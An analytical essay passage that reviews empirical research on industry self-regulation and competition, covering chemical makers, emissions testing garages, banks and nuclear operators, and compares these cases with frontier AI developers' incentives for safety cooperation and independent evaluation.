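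Companies that joined were also dirtier than others in their line of business, perhaps because membership shielded them from scrutiny. Two later papers tried to correct for differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used facts such as whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used the pressure firms faced from pollution regulators.

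| Study | Plants | Years | Outcome for members, compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–96 | Emissions improved no faster |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Toxicity-weighted pollution 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year (0.66 with another method) |

The programme therefore seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, which it may have increased. Both methods found a reduction in accidents, though the larger estimate, a fall of 69 per cent, may be too high because pressure from pollution regulators could also have made managers more careful about accidents. A plausible explanation is that members were protecting their reputation. An explosion makes the news and reminds people of Bhopal, while routine emissions attract less attention. AI developers might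 likewise cooperate well to prevent embarrassing incidents, such as an agent's escape, but much less well on the pace of development.

Responsible Care may have achieved less than INPO because it lacked sanctions, but King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition. Comparing the two programmes cannot show how much each of these three differences mattered. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling took a more favourable view of Responsible Care, citing research in which pressure from other executives mattered more than the power to expel members.

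The programme made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. The White House accord on AI provides for such checks but not for enforcement.

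### Testing stations with more and fewer rivals

Comparing whole industries leaves many differences uncontrolled. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied private garages that test cars' exhaust in New York State, all under the same rules. A garage that wrongly passes a polluting car pleases the owner, who may return for repairs, but exposes other people to the fumes. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less.

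Their data cover 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, and the average test took place at a station with 1.6 of them. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so a station with one more rival nearby passed about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

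The effect varied in ways that suggest cheating. The table shows the change in the pass rate for each extra rival, adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the area. Four of the estimates are sums of two coefficients.

| Group | Change per extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All stations | +0.09 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations open for a year or less | +0.29 |
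| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | 0.00 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Stations that test only their owner's fleet | −0.82 |

A mechanic can cheat by erasing a car's fault codes just before the test, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take some driving to complete. Competition affected only cars from before the 2001 model year. These were easier to pass dishonestly because the rules allowed them two unfinished checks, while newer cars were allowed only one.

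Fleet stations serve as a comparison group because other stations cannot take their customers. If competition alone explained the results, fleet stations' pass rates should not depend on the number of nearby stations. But they fell by 0.82 points for each nearby station, a much larger change than the rise at other stations. Something else about crowded areas, such as harder driving, may wear out fleet cars. If it also wears out private cars, the estimates understate the effect of competition on cheating. Still, the comparison would be clearer if fleet pass rates had not changed.

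This is good evidence that rivalry can make firms less careful, though the effect is small. Earlier research on older kinds of test, which Bennett and colleagues cite, estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. One extra rival adds about one car per 100. Enforcement did not remove the temptation to cheat. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

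Carmakers also cheated more on emissions where they faced stronger competition, according to research reported in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The research compared cars' real emissions with the competition they faced, measured by the maker's market share and the number of similar models.

The evaluators who test AI models are the closest counterparts to the garages, because developers choose their evaluators. If many evaluators competed for the work, a developer could pick a lenient one. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence of this in finance, where bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. An industry with few developers and many evaluators could therefore have lax audits, and the developers' shares of compute would not reveal the cause.

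### Whether competition makes banks riskier

Economists have studied competition and risk most thoroughly in banking, but they disagree about how the two are related. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition leads banks to take more risk by reducing the future profits they would lose if they failed. For example, a bank might face a gamble with an even chance of earning it $6 million or ruining it, with insurance repaying depositors if it fails. A bank whose future profits are worth $10 million should refuse, because the expected gain is $3 million and the expected loss is $5 million. If competition reduces those future profits to $4 million, the expected loss falls to $2 million and the gamble becomes worth taking. Keeley found that large American banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest to uninsured depositors,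 who evidently considered them safer.

*Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2006) found the opposite. In data from the United States and many other countries, banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. Banks with few competitors can charge higher interest on loans, and borrowers who owe more interest may take bigger risks to make a profit.

Zigraiova and Havranek (2016), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relation between competition and stability on average. The results depended systematically on how researchers had measured competition and stability. The average could be near zero because competition increases stability in some ways and reduces it in others, and these effects cancel out.

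Both mechanisms may have counterparts in AI. Keeley's mechanism resembles the role of B in Gan's model, where a developer with a valuable existing business has more to protect. The other mechanism could apply to rented compute. If a few cloud companies charged high prices, a developer might have to release models sooner to pay its bills, but nobody has measured such an effect.

Voluntary supervision of large US investment banks failed even though there were few of them. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme that let these banks assess much of their own risk. By 2008 only five big independent ones remained, as few as there are American frontier developers. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices, and the agency's chairman ended the programme that year, calling it "fundamentally flawed". A failure at one bank threatened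 the others, as an accident at one nuclear plant threatened other plants, but the banks had no equivalent of INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body.

### How far the cases resemble AI

The entries in this table are judgments, and some would change with the product or the period.

| Case | Can outsiders observe conduct? | Can the harm be reversed? | First-mover prize | Foreign rivals | Regulator |
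|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC makers | Yes, partly from air samples | Over decades | Moderate, for substitutes | Yes, under the same treaty | National agencies |
| Nuclear operators | Yes, for inspectors | Hardly, after a large release | Very small | Few | NRC, which can shut plants |
| Chemical makers | Emissions yes, safety practices less so | Emissions partly, deaths not | Depends on the product | Many | Several, but none enforced the codes |
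| Testing stations | Only through audits and statistics | Partly | Very small | None | State, which can revoke licences |
| Banks | Partly, through accounts and supervisors | Partly, at great cost | Usually small | Many | Central banks and supervisors |
| Frontier AI developers | Releases yes, internal progress mostly not | Possibly not at all | Possibly enormous | Yes, especially in China | EU can withdraw models; US states mostly require disclosure |

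Frontier AI has few firms, which ought to make cooperation on safety easier, but it compares badly with the nuclear industry on every measure. The most important difference is probably how much a firm gains from being ahead. Nuclear operators had little to gain, so they could share their methods and lend each other inspectors. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* expressed doubt that oil drillers could fully copy INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, because their industry is more fragmented, they are more concerned about antitrust law than regulated utilities are, and they have trade secrets to protect. AI developers are less fragmented than oil drillers, but they also have antitrust concerns and trade secrets.

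AI developers could still copy part of INPO's design. An outside body could grade every developer and show all the grades to every developer's chief executive, while reporting serious dangers to a regulator. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's graders, the body's inspectors would need access to unreleased models. The regulator would need the power to stop a developer.

The best-known cases are also a selected sample. People study the Montreal Protocol and INPO because they are remembered as successes, while industries that never tried to restrain themselves leave little to study. Both cases followed a frightening event, and Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes have emerged only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

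Studying only the industries that restrained themselves can make concentration look more helpful than it is. Suppose that 40 concentrated industries and 10 fragmented ones face a shared danger, and that a tenth of each group restrains itself. Historians would find four concentrated successes and one fragmented one, although concentration made no difference. To avoid this mistake, a researcher would have to list the industries that faced such a danger before finding out how each behaved.
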